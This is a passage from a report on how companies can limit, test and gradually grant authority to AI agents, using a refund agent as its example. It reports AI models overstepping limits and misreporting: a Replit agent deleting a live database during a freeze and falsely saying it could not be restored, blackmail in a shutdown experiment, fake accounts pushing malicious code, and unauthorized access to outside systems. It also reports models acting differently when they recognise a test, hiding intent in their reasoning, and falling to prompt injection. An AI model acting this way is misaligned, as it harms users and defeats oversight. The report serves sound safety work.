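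The retailer could write a similar plan when it first accepts its agent. The plan might allow engineers to install a newer model from the same supplier, with the same tools and refund limit, if the new version passes 500 stored cases and two weeks of shadow running. Because the tests and pass marks would already be agreed, 60 days' notice should be enough. A higher refund limit or a new tool would still need its own approval.

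The plan's weakness is that whoever writes it has to choose tests for a model they have never seen. A more capable model might find a way around the refund cap that its predecessor never tried, and 500 cases written for the predecessor might not reveal it. The plan should therefore let engineers stop the change even when every test has passed.

### What remains in dispute

Supporters of gates can accept much of this, because a gate doesn't have to grant permission forever. The grid's limited operational notification already reduces a generator's permission when something fails, and the World Economic Forum's profile lists events that require a new authorization. Shajari concedes that a system that misses a change will leave the old authority in place. A 60-day approval would still end on day 60, even if nobody noticed the change. But an expiry date doesn't help if the fraudsters arrive on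 day three, so a retailer has good reason to use both expiry dates and continuous authorization.

Shajari also accepts much of the case for gates. The design lets an agent earn more authority in stages, starting in a simulation or with practice trades, but the agent may not judge its own evidence. Any change that would permit even one request the system previously refused must satisfy a promotion policy. Shajari also suggests that authority could fall faster than it rises, with waiting periods to keep it from repeatedly rising and falling.

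The main remaining disagreement is whether a person must approve each increase. Shajari's promotion policy can require human approval but doesn't have to. Software can reasonably decide when to restore an earlier level if the agent's mistakes are easy to reverse, since somebody has already accepted that level under the same conditions. This is riskier for payments, because the monitor might signal too soon that a fraud is over. Attackers could also exploit automatic reductions, for instance by faking signs of trouble until the agent can no longer work.

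The case for gates is stronger when an agent would rise to a level of authority it has never held. No earlier decision covers that level, and the evidence comes from smaller or easier work. Shajari's design would let software grant the increase as long as the new level stayed below the ceiling, but the prototype tested only the loss and recovery of authority, not a first promotion.

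## The case for limiting the agent first

Gates and continuous authorization both rely on evidence about how an agent behaves. Supporters of a third view trust that evidence less. They want a company to decide how much harm it could bear, then set up the agent's accounts so that it cannot cause more, however well it has done in tests.

The main reason given for limiting an agent first is that nobody can test everything it might do. Six government cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain explain why in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An agent picks its own tools and may use them in an order its designers never considered. It may also respond differently when given the same request twice. The agencies add that small changes in wording can alter the results of current security tests, and that such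 gaps can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

An agent also reads material written by strangers, and it does not reliably distinguish information from instructions. A sentence in a customer's complaint can therefore change what a refund agent does. Security engineers call this prompt injection. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely and asks what the surrounding systems would still prevent. Limits designed this way keep working when the supplier replaces the model. For example, a $2,000 daily cap on payments from a retailer's refund account still applies after the change.

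### The deletion of SaaStr's database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with Replit. Replit is a service whose AI agent writes and runs code in response to plain-language requests. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin announced the deletion in an 18 July post, which The Stack reproduces.

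Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his approval. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the app used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, and the agent had direct access to it. The freeze existed only as text, so only the agent's compliance protected the records.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he recovered himself. According to Fortune (2025), the agent also said it had panicked when its queries came back empty, though a model's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence of what caused them.

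A separate development database or a read-only login to the live one would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent's reason for attempting it. Further testing might not have helped, because few testers would think to combine a freeze with empty query results. However, there may have been a warning. SaaStr reports that the agent kept changing code during freezes, and a stricter customer might have treated the first such change as a failed test and cut off the agent's access.

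Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced changes within days. The company began separating development and live databases automatically. This feature was still in beta that month, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit also improved its tools for restoring data, gave the agent access to the instructions for using those tools, and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed most of these changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

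According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. Its changes to the structure of the development database reach the live one only when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and offers a trial on a temporary copy. An update can still destroy live data, but only if the user approves it. Some customers waited a long time for full separation because apps they had copied under an older system kept sharing one database with the original, including the published versions, until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026.

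### The ordinary means

Engineers have used most of these limits for decades to control human employees and ordinary programs. The basic one is least privilege, which means giving an account only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's payments, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, gains all that access, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done the work. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, narrow permissions and short-lived credentials.

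When an agent works for an employee, Podala Narasimha would let it do only what both the agent and the employee are permitted to do. Otherwise a clerk who cannot open the payroll files could get the agent to open them.

Read-only access prevents an agent from changing records, but the agent may still reveal what it reads. Podala Narasimha borrows a rule of thumb that serious harm usually requires three things in the same session: material from untrusted sources, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send information out or change something. A company can make an agent much safer by removing any one of them. For example, the retailer could let an agent read complaints and customer files but have a clerk send the replies.

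Caps limit the damage from whatever the agent is still allowed to do. The most the retailer can lose through the refund account is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices. If accountants find bad refunds after 28 days, a cap of $2,000 a day allows losses of up to $56,000. Caps on the number of actions matter too, because an agent might repeatedly restart a failing program when the fault is in a database, and each restart would make the outage worse.

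For larger actions, the company can require a clerk to approve each request. If the agent requests an $800 refund, the software holds the request and shows the clerk the recipient, the amount and the reason. The approval covers only that exact request and soon expires, so the agent needs new approval if it changes the amount to $8,000. Clerks who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

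A delay gives people time to undo a mistake. The retailer could hold each refund for 24 hours before instructing the bank, and Replit can recover a live database for seven days after a user removes it. But a delay is useful only if somebody checks for mistakes before it ends.

Finally, an automatic cut-off stops the agent when something looks wrong, such as a run of refused requests or several failed repairs of the same program. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice in August after several incidents in which AI models had acted without permission. The NCSC wants organizations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the network and the model (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). American agencies followed in October with ten voluntary practices for handling agents that go wrong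 (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

Microsoft plans a less drastic response, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks*. Its controls would reassess an agent's risk while it works. An agent that came across untrusted material could lose permission to change data but still be allowed to read it. At higher risk, a person would have to approve important actions, or the company could isolate or stop the agent. This is a form of continuous authorization in which the agent could never have more authority than the employee who sponsors it.

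### Permissions by environment

Podala Narasimha combines several of these limits in a table for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. Companies usually build software, rehearse its release and serve customers in separate environments, called development, staging and production. In the table, the same agent has different permissions in each.

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
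|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading logs | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal before it takes effect |
| Act, such as restarting a program | Automatic | Automatic, with notice to staff | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

Under these rules, Replit's agent could have proposed deleting the live records but could not have deleted them, even with Lemkin's approval. The table also makes proposing a useful middle level, because the agent can fully prepare a repair in production and a person then decides whether to apply it.

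But sorting actions by name is not enough. Changing the number of running copies of a program is routine, but reducing it to zero cuts off customers much as deletion would. Podala Narasimha's rules therefore check the details of each request and reject any that would set the number to zero. Two separate systems enforce that rule, so a mistake in one does not remove the protection. The paper is a design study and reports no measurements of how well the limits work or how much they slow the agent.

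### Where limits fall short

An agent can do harm using only permitted actions. Suppose the retailer's agent is allowed to look up orders and email customers. If it confuses two customers with the same name, it could send one of them the other's address and purchase history. The retailer can forbid particular combinations of actions, but only those it thinks of, and testers face the same difficulty. Podala Narasimha concedes that a rule cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise, and that an agent with no power to act can still mislead people with a false summary. The retailer therefore still needs evidence about how the agent behaves within its limits.

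Tight limits also remove much of the benefit. Suppose clerks spend four minutes on each of 1,000 refunds a day, or about 67 hours in total. If the agent prepares the refunds and a clerk spends a minute approving each one, the clerks still spend about 17 hours. If they approve only the 200 refunds above $50, they spend about three. Blocking an agent's access to the internet also makes it less useful, since it can no longer look up technical documentation.

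The six agencies accept this drawback. They advise organizations never to give agents broad access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice would probably rule out Utah's prescription pilots. It is a sensible starting point for a company that knows little about its agent, but a company that followed it permanently would disregard good evidence about the agent and the harm done by slow or missing human service.

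Limits can also fail. The NCSC warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them. More ordinary failures are also likely, because people must write the rules and keep them consistent as tools and staff change. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up and still relies on that check after an attacker has taken over one of the system's components.

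A second limit adds less protection than expected if both limits can fail for the same reason. If each limit misses 1 percent of forbidden requests, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss about 1 in 10,000. But if one engineer misunderstood the refund policy and wrote the same error into both, they will miss the same requests.

### Acceptance tests for the limits

The failure in Lemkin's case was simpler. He wrongly assumed that the development and live databases were separate. He could have discovered the mistake in a few minutes by adding a dummy record in development and looking for it in the live app. Replit's documentation now describes a similar check, in which users create a record in the published app and look for it in the production database.

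A company should therefore test the limits on an agent before relying on them, as a reactor's owner tests the shutdown system before first criticality. Testing the limits is much easier than testing the agent, because an engineer can list all the agent's accounts, tools and permissions, just as one can list the tags in a chemical plant. The engineer can also send a forbidden request with an ordinary script instead of waiting for the agent to misbehave. The table lists proposed tests for the refund agent, all of which use test accounts.

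| Limit | Test | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Use the agent's credentials to try each forbidden type of action, then try a permitted one after they expire | Every attempt fails |
| Read-only access | Try to change and delete a dummy record | The record stays the same |
| Daily cap | Send refunds in every currency until the total would pass the cap | The system refuses the refund that would exceed it |
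| Approval of one request | Approve a refund, then change the amount | The system asks for a new approval |
| Delay | Cancel a refund during the 24 hours | No money leaves the account |
| Cut-off | Trigger it during a long job | The agent takes no further action after a set number of seconds |

The engineer should also confirm that permitted refunds still go through. When two controls enforce the same rule, Podala Narasimha recommends switching off the first and checking that the second stops the request alone. If the company tests only the complete system, the first control may catch everything and hide a failure in the second. The six agencies also want organizations to check regularly whether the agent itself can get past its safeguards, which a script cannot show.

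### Combining limits with gates

Most supporters of limits also accept gates. Podala Narasimha suggests that companies first let agents observe and propose in production, then allow more autonomy for one type of action at a time as evidence accumulates. The six agencies also recommend phased deployment, with a return to less autonomy after failures. Australia's agency advised in July that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. SaaStr drew the same lesson after its database was deleted.

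The retailer can use both methods, setting the agent's ceiling based on what the business would lose if the agent did the worst thing its permissions allowed, and using gates to decide how much authority to grant below that ceiling. If the retailer could bear a loss of $60,000 and its accountants take 28 days to find bad refunds, the daily cap should not exceed about $2,140, even if the agent has a perfect record. If the accountants start checking every week, the retailer could raise the ceiling to about $8,570 a day without learning anything new about the agent. The agent would still need good results at a gate before the retailer let it refund more each day.

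Faster checking does not help where a single action, such as publishing every customer's medical records, could cause a loss the company cannot bear. An agent's clean history makes such an action seem less likely but does not reduce the harm if it happens. The company should keep that action out of the agent's reach at every gate.

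## Does behaviour under test predict behaviour at work?

An electrical transformer that turns 33,000 volts into 400 at the factory will do the same on site, unless somebody damages it in transit or connects it wrongly. Its output depends on its windings and its load, and engineers can reproduce both in a test hall. Staged acceptance relies on this kind of consistency. If a refund agent behaved one way in tests and another way at work, a retailer could take it through every gate and learn very little about how it would use the authority it gained.

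An agent's job may involve different tasks and data from the test, as well as systems and people that the test left out. Chemical plants have both problems, which is why they undergo site and integration tests. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and run their full pollution controls only then. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from real work without anyone intending it.

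### Different tasks and data

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) into a single index. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on it. Epoch also gave six models, including these two, tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the standard on any task. A company choosing between the two by index score would have had no reason to expect this gap.

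A score of 65 percent means the work satisfied 65 percent of the items on the graders' list. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye still count this as a failed task because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A refund agent could make the same mistake if the order database stopped responding and the agent concluded that the customer had never bought anything.

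That October round used only 11 tasks, all from one employer (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). This is too little evidence to estimate the usual gap between performance on benchmarks and at work, but it does show what a company can learn by testing an agent on its own work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. Designing a graphic in Epoch's style, which takes more judgement, still went badly.

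*Research acceleration* (2026) reports an even wider spread within OpenAI's own research work. It estimates that between 1 August and 18 October, the company's agents succeeded without human help 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These figures are a reason to accept agents separately for each class of task. Suppose a company requires 75 percent success before it lets an agent work with its output checked only afterwards. If the test contained 93 monitoring tasks and 7 coding tasks, an agent with OpenAI's success rates would average about 75 percent and pass. The company would then accept it for coding, where it fails three times out of four. With a separate pass mark for each class, the company would accept the agent only for monitoring.

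A model that leads on a general benchmark can also be weaker than its overall score suggests in a particular field. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields but call it bad at software engineering. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, led Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by three on the software part.

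A retailer could therefore accept its agent separately for lost parcels, damaged goods and gift cards. It shouldn't divide the work too finely, because each class needs enough cases of its own. A reasonable rule is to group tasks that are likely to go wrong for the same reasons.

Even a success rate measured at work can mislead. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. But OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If clerks learn to keep the awkward refunds for themselves, the agent's success rate will rise without the agent getting any better. A manager who then gave the agent more authority would be handing it the cases the clerks had held back.

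### Other systems and people

Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* points out that benchmark tasks are mostly well defined and self-contained, so high scores would not mean that an agent could do a whole job. The ORGWorld benchmark comes closer to a job by putting agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and they have to follow an organization's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

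Part of the difficulty is that small error rates add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 67 percent of the time, if the errors are independent. In practice they often aren't. An agent may catch and repair its own mistake, or it may save a wrong note in a customer's file and rely on it for the rest of the day.

ORGWorld is still a simulation, so it cannot reproduce how real people respond to an agent. Suppose customers discover that the retailer's agent refunds anyone who says a parcel arrived wet. They tell their friends, and a month later wet parcels make up a fifth of all claims. No set of cases collected before launch could contain this pattern, because the agent caused it. The retailer can find out how customers will respond only by giving the agent some live authority, which is a good reason to keep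 that authority small at first.

### When a model recognizes the test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. They asked several models how likely each one was to be a test. Given one test and one real interaction, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would correctly pick out the test about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the human comparison group reached 92 percent. Both models and people did better on agents' tasks than on ordinary chats.

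A model's recognizing a test is a problem only if it changes the model's behaviour. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, gave models an email account at a fictional company. The model read in the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was a test.

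This is a large difference, but the researchers did not assign the model's beliefs at random, so the runs in which it called the situation real may have differed in other ways. A model's statement about what it believes may also be wrong. The scenario was far more dramatic than a day of processing refunds.

In a more tightly controlled experiment, *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add certain labels to its code when it classified a task as an evaluation, and to leave them out otherwise. They then adjusted the model's internal activity to suppress its recognition of tests, a technique called steering. The model began to write code as it would at work, even when the prompt contained a clue that it was a test. The researchers had planted this harmless habit themselves, so the experiment does not show that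 steering would expose a habit nobody knew about. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which the supplier of a commercial model has and its customers usually don't.

Anthropic has looked inside its own models for signs that they recognise tests. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

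In the same post, cheema fairly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour when it recognised a test. The 43 percent could include cases where suspecting a test made the model answer more formally and cases where it made the model decide against a fraud. A buyer would ignore the more formal answers but refuse to deploy a model that avoided fraud only because it suspected a test. The figure also comes from audit scenarios, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work.

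The same uncertainty affects a dispute over a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. For example, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

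Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A retailer has the same problem when a new version of its agent passes a test that the old one failed. The agent may have improved, or it may only have become better at recognising that test.

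A model can also mistake real work for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured evaluation gave them a real connection. Bad behaviour can go unseen when a model recognises a test, and a model that wrongly believes it is being tested may be less careful with real systems. Engineers who tell an agent that it is working in a sandbox need to check that this is true.

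### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic publishes its own assessment of how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. In August it raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

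METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or the training had worked. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk. They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal report, and examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

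The review concerns catastrophes, so it provides little evidence about how often a refund agent pays the wrong amount. But its reasoning still matters for acceptance. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, the evidence of its safety doesn't apply to a more capable model that the supplier releases later.

### The agent's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can check it for bad intentions, but training can make that reasoning less revealing. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described in October how it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

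The model openly mentioned shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them, so a tester who read only its reasoning would have seen a great improvement where there was none. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) had reported a similar result at OpenAI. When researchers deliberately penalized a model for writing about cheating, it learned to hide its intent and went on cheating. Google cites its own accident to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. But a customer cannot easily check how a supplier trained a model, or whether the supplier made the same mistake without noticing.

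Written reasoning is still worth reading, because a statement from the agent that it will skip the fraud check is good evidence of a fault. The absence of such a statement is weak evidence that the agent ran the check. The retailer should therefore base its acceptance criterion on what the agent did, by checking the fraud system's own log for a request from the agent before each refund.

### Four ways to narrow the gap

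Organizations can bring their tests closer to the job in several ways. The ratings in the table are judgements, explained below.

| Method | Different tasks and data | Other systems and people | Recognition of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Strong, because the cases are current and real | Weak, because nobody responds to the agent | Fair, if the tools seem live |
| Replay of real cases | Strong for past work, weak for new kinds | Weak, because the record follows what people did | Weak, because old dates may give it away |
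| Faults introduced on purpose | Limited to faults that somebody thought of | Good for broken tools and hostile messages | Weak, because odd events look staged |
| Unannounced checks after release | Good for the kinds of case they include | Good, because the systems and staff are real | Best of the four, if the cases look ordinary |

**Shadow running** compares an agent's decisions with those of staff on the same live cases. Suppose the retailer's agent and clerks both decide 2,000 refund requests and disagree on 80. A senior clerk reviews those 80 without seeing who gave which answer, and finds that the agent was wrong in 50 and the clerks in 30. The agent and clerks agree in 96 percent of cases, and the known error rate is 2.5 percent for the agent and 1.5 percent for the clerks.

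As with Utah's physicians, agreement can hide a mistake that both sides made, so the senior clerk should check a sample of the agreed cases as well.

Shadow running works best for single decisions. If the agent would have asked for a photograph of the broken vase but the clerk paid without one, the customer never receives the agent's request, so nobody learns how that conversation would have gone. The method also cannot show whether the bank would have accepted the agent's payment.

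Real requests contain few clues that the work is a test, but the tools may supply some. If every payment produces the same confirmation number, for example, a capable model could detect the test. Engineers can look for such clues by borrowing the method of Needham and colleagues, mixing shadow transcripts with live ones and having a model sort them. If the model does better than chance, the engineers should find out which clues it used. If it does no better, the clues may be gone, though a model could also recognize a test and not report it.

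**Replay** tests the agent on past cases. In a test described in People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, the freelance marketplace Upwork gave three AI models 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed to their clients' satisfaction. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job and marked some as critical or important. A job counted as complete only if it met all the criteria marked this way. This is a better acceptance rule than an average score, because a refund sent to the wrong account is a failure even if the amount is right and the message is polite.

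Upwork's results are limited because it included only fixed-price jobs that a person had finished and a client had accepted, which excluded jobs that failed or ended in a dispute. A retailer that replayed only its closed refunds would leave out similar cases, perhaps without noticing. It should also replay disputed cases and frauds it discovered late.

An advantage of replay over shadow running is that the retailer already knows how last year's cases turned out. The retailer can also run the same cases on the old and new versions of an agent. But engineers must remove everything recorded after the decision, or the agent may read the clerk's note that the refund was approved. They should also hold some cases back, because once they have adjusted the agent's instructions to get 500 stored cases right, those cases no longer show how it will handle new ones.

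**Deliberate faults** test how the agent handles situations that ordinary cases rarely contain. The retailer's engineers could make the order database return nothing, merge two customers' files, or write a complaint with a hidden instruction to double the refund. To pass, the agent should have to report the fault and stop. GPT-6 Astra would have failed this criterion in Epoch's experiment, because it treated a fault in its own set-up as a result.

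Testing an agent against a list of faults shows how it handles those faults, but not how often they will occur or how it will handle others. The stranger the fault, the more likely the agent is to suspect that it is being tested. Engineers also have to isolate the test properly. AISI, for example, no longer enables internet access by default in its tests of hacking ability.

Unannounced checks after release come closest to observing the agent at work. A few employees of the retailer could order goods as ordinary customers, return them with the wrong receipt, and see whether the agent gives a refund. Any wrongful refund would go to the retailer's own staff. Researchers caught Volkswagen in much the same way, by measuring its cars' exhaust on ordinary roads instead of in the laboratory.

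These checks find a fault only after the agent has gained the authority to act on it, and by then the fault may already have harmed real customers. The retailer also cannot stage the worst cases, such as the publication of its whole customer database, so for these it has to rely on limits on what the agent can do.

The retailer can also search its records of real decisions, but it has to include all the relevant ones. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorized access and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incident of similar or greater severity. If the retailer checked only the refunds in its payment system, it could likewise miss those its agent issued as gift cards.

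### What would settle the question

Two kinds of experiment would help, because an agent can fail at work through lack of skill or lack of restraint. To test skill, companies would need to record the error rate they expected for each class of task at each gate, then measure the live rate with the same reviewers and definition of an error. If forecasts of 2 percent were usually followed by live rates between 1 and 3 percent, across many agents and changes of model, companies could place a good deal of trust in the gates. If live rates bore little relation to the forecasts, companies would do better to skip the elaborate tests and spend the money on limits and monitoring.

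A study of whether test results predict performance at work would have to include some agents that narrowly failed their tests. If it included only agents with good results, it could miss a real connection. A company could give the agents that narrowly failed small, reversible tasks, have a clerk approve each action, and count the clerk's corrections.

To test restraint, researchers would randomly assign an agent's runs to one of two versions of the same tempting case, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looked like live work. Both versions would run in an isolated copy of the company's systems. The supplier could repeat the experiment with steering to suppress the model's recognition of tests. This design would avoid the main weakness of the blackmail result, in which the model sorted its own runs.

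If the agent took forbidden actions more often when the signs of a test were removed, its good conduct in a sandbox should not count towards passing a gate, although its accuracy there might. If the rates matched across several models and many kinds of temptation, test recognition would be a much smaller worry. It would still be a possibility, because a model that recognised both versions of the case as tests would behave equally well in each.

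## How much failure-free operation justifies the next stage?

Suppose a retailer has made its tests as much like the job as it can, and its refund agent then handles 100 refunds in a row without a mistake. Whether clerks can stop approving each refund depends on what failure rate the retailer can tolerate and how sure it wants to be that the agent's rate is lower. A few hundred or a few thousand checked refunds may be enough if a failure would cause only a small, everyday loss, but the retailer could not afford to check enough refunds to show that the agent will almost never cause a disaster.

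### The zero-failure formula

Let p be the unknown share of refunds the agent gets wrong in the long run. Assume for now that the refunds are independent, so a mistake on one doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next. The agent then gets one refund right with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent that gets 1 refund in 100 wrong on average still has a 37 percent chance of getting 100 in a row right, so the manager's evidence is weak.

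To rule out a failure rate p with confidence C, the retailer needs a run so long that an agent with that rate would get through it with probability 1 − C at most. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C, taking logarithms and solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

The retailer rounds the result up. The table uses 95 percent confidence and assumes that a clerk needs a minute to check each refund.

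| Failure rate to rule out | Clean refunds needed | Clerk's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 | 500 hours |

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same numbers, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. Dividing 3 by the number of consecutive failure-free cases gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. For example, 250 cases without a failure, matching the number of patients in the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, would support a bound no lower than about 1.2 percent.

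The 95 percent confidence level means that an agent that fails on at least 1 percent of refunds would pass the 299-refund test no more than 5 percent of the time. The probability that an agent that passed has a failure rate below 1 percent need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how reliable such agents usually are.

If the retailer wants to allow one failure, it has to add the probability of exactly one, which is np(1 − p)^(n − 1). The number of refunds needed to rule out a 1 percent failure rate then rises from 299 to 473, or to 628 if the retailer allows two failures. Allowing some failures makes sense because an agent that fails only 0.2 percent of the time would still fail the zero-failure test 45 percent of the time.

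*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the formula to a software gate that stops requiring approval for a type of action after enough clean runs. The default is 10 runs, which can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9 percent. The paper proposes 29 runs for work such as reading files, 59 for ordinary commands and 149 for changes to business logic. The gate always requires approval for 13 types of action, including destructive commands.

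Some agents handle the cases they are confident about and pass the rest to people. Only the cases they handle should count toward the failure-free record. *READY or Not* (2026) counts this way when it tests such systems on 375 cases that were not used to set their thresholds. If an agent handled 100 of the 375 and got them all right, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3 percent. Counting all 375 would wrongly give 0.8 percent.

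### Deciding as the results arrive

The gate in *Scan the Skill* restarts its count whenever a person rejects an action, so a bad agent can keep trying until it passes. An agent that fails 5 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing any given set of 59 actions without a failure, but by the paper's own calculation it will manage a run of 59 after 392 actions on average. That is how long the gate takes to promote an agent with the failure rate it should exclude, though the paper presents it as the work required to earn autonomy. An agent that failed 1 percent of the time would need about 81 actions on average.

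A retailer can make the same mistake with a fixed test. Suppose it plans a test of 299 refunds with no failures, sees one failure and extends the test to 473, then sees another and extends it to 628. Each test by itself would pass an agent with a 1 percent failure rate no more than 5 percent of the time. Given all three chances, the same agent would pass 9.3 percent of the time.

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a way around this, the sequential test, which lets a tester look at the results after every case. One version works like a bet. The retailer picks a failure rate it would be happy with, say 0.2 percent, and one it won't accept, say 1 percent, and starts with an imaginary dollar. After each clean refund it multiplies its money by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, because an agent with the lower failure rate is that much more likely to produce a clean refund. After each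 failure it multiplies its money by 0.002/0.01, or one fifth. The agent passes if the money reaches $20.

If the agent actually fails 1 percent of the time, the bet is fair, so on average the money neither grows nor shrinks. Starting from $1, it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the test runs. A worse agent has an even smaller chance. An agent with no failures passes after 373 refunds, 74 more than in the fixed test, and each failure adds about 200 refunds. The retailer can also set a low amount at which it stops, so that it doesn't keep testing an agent that is unlikely to pass.

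Trials may also fail to settle whether an agent passes. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), an agent needed a pass rate of 85 percent, but after 50 trials the lower end of the estimated range was 78.9 percent, and the verdict was "inconclusive". A tester who then runs more trials should use a sequential rule, for the reason just given.

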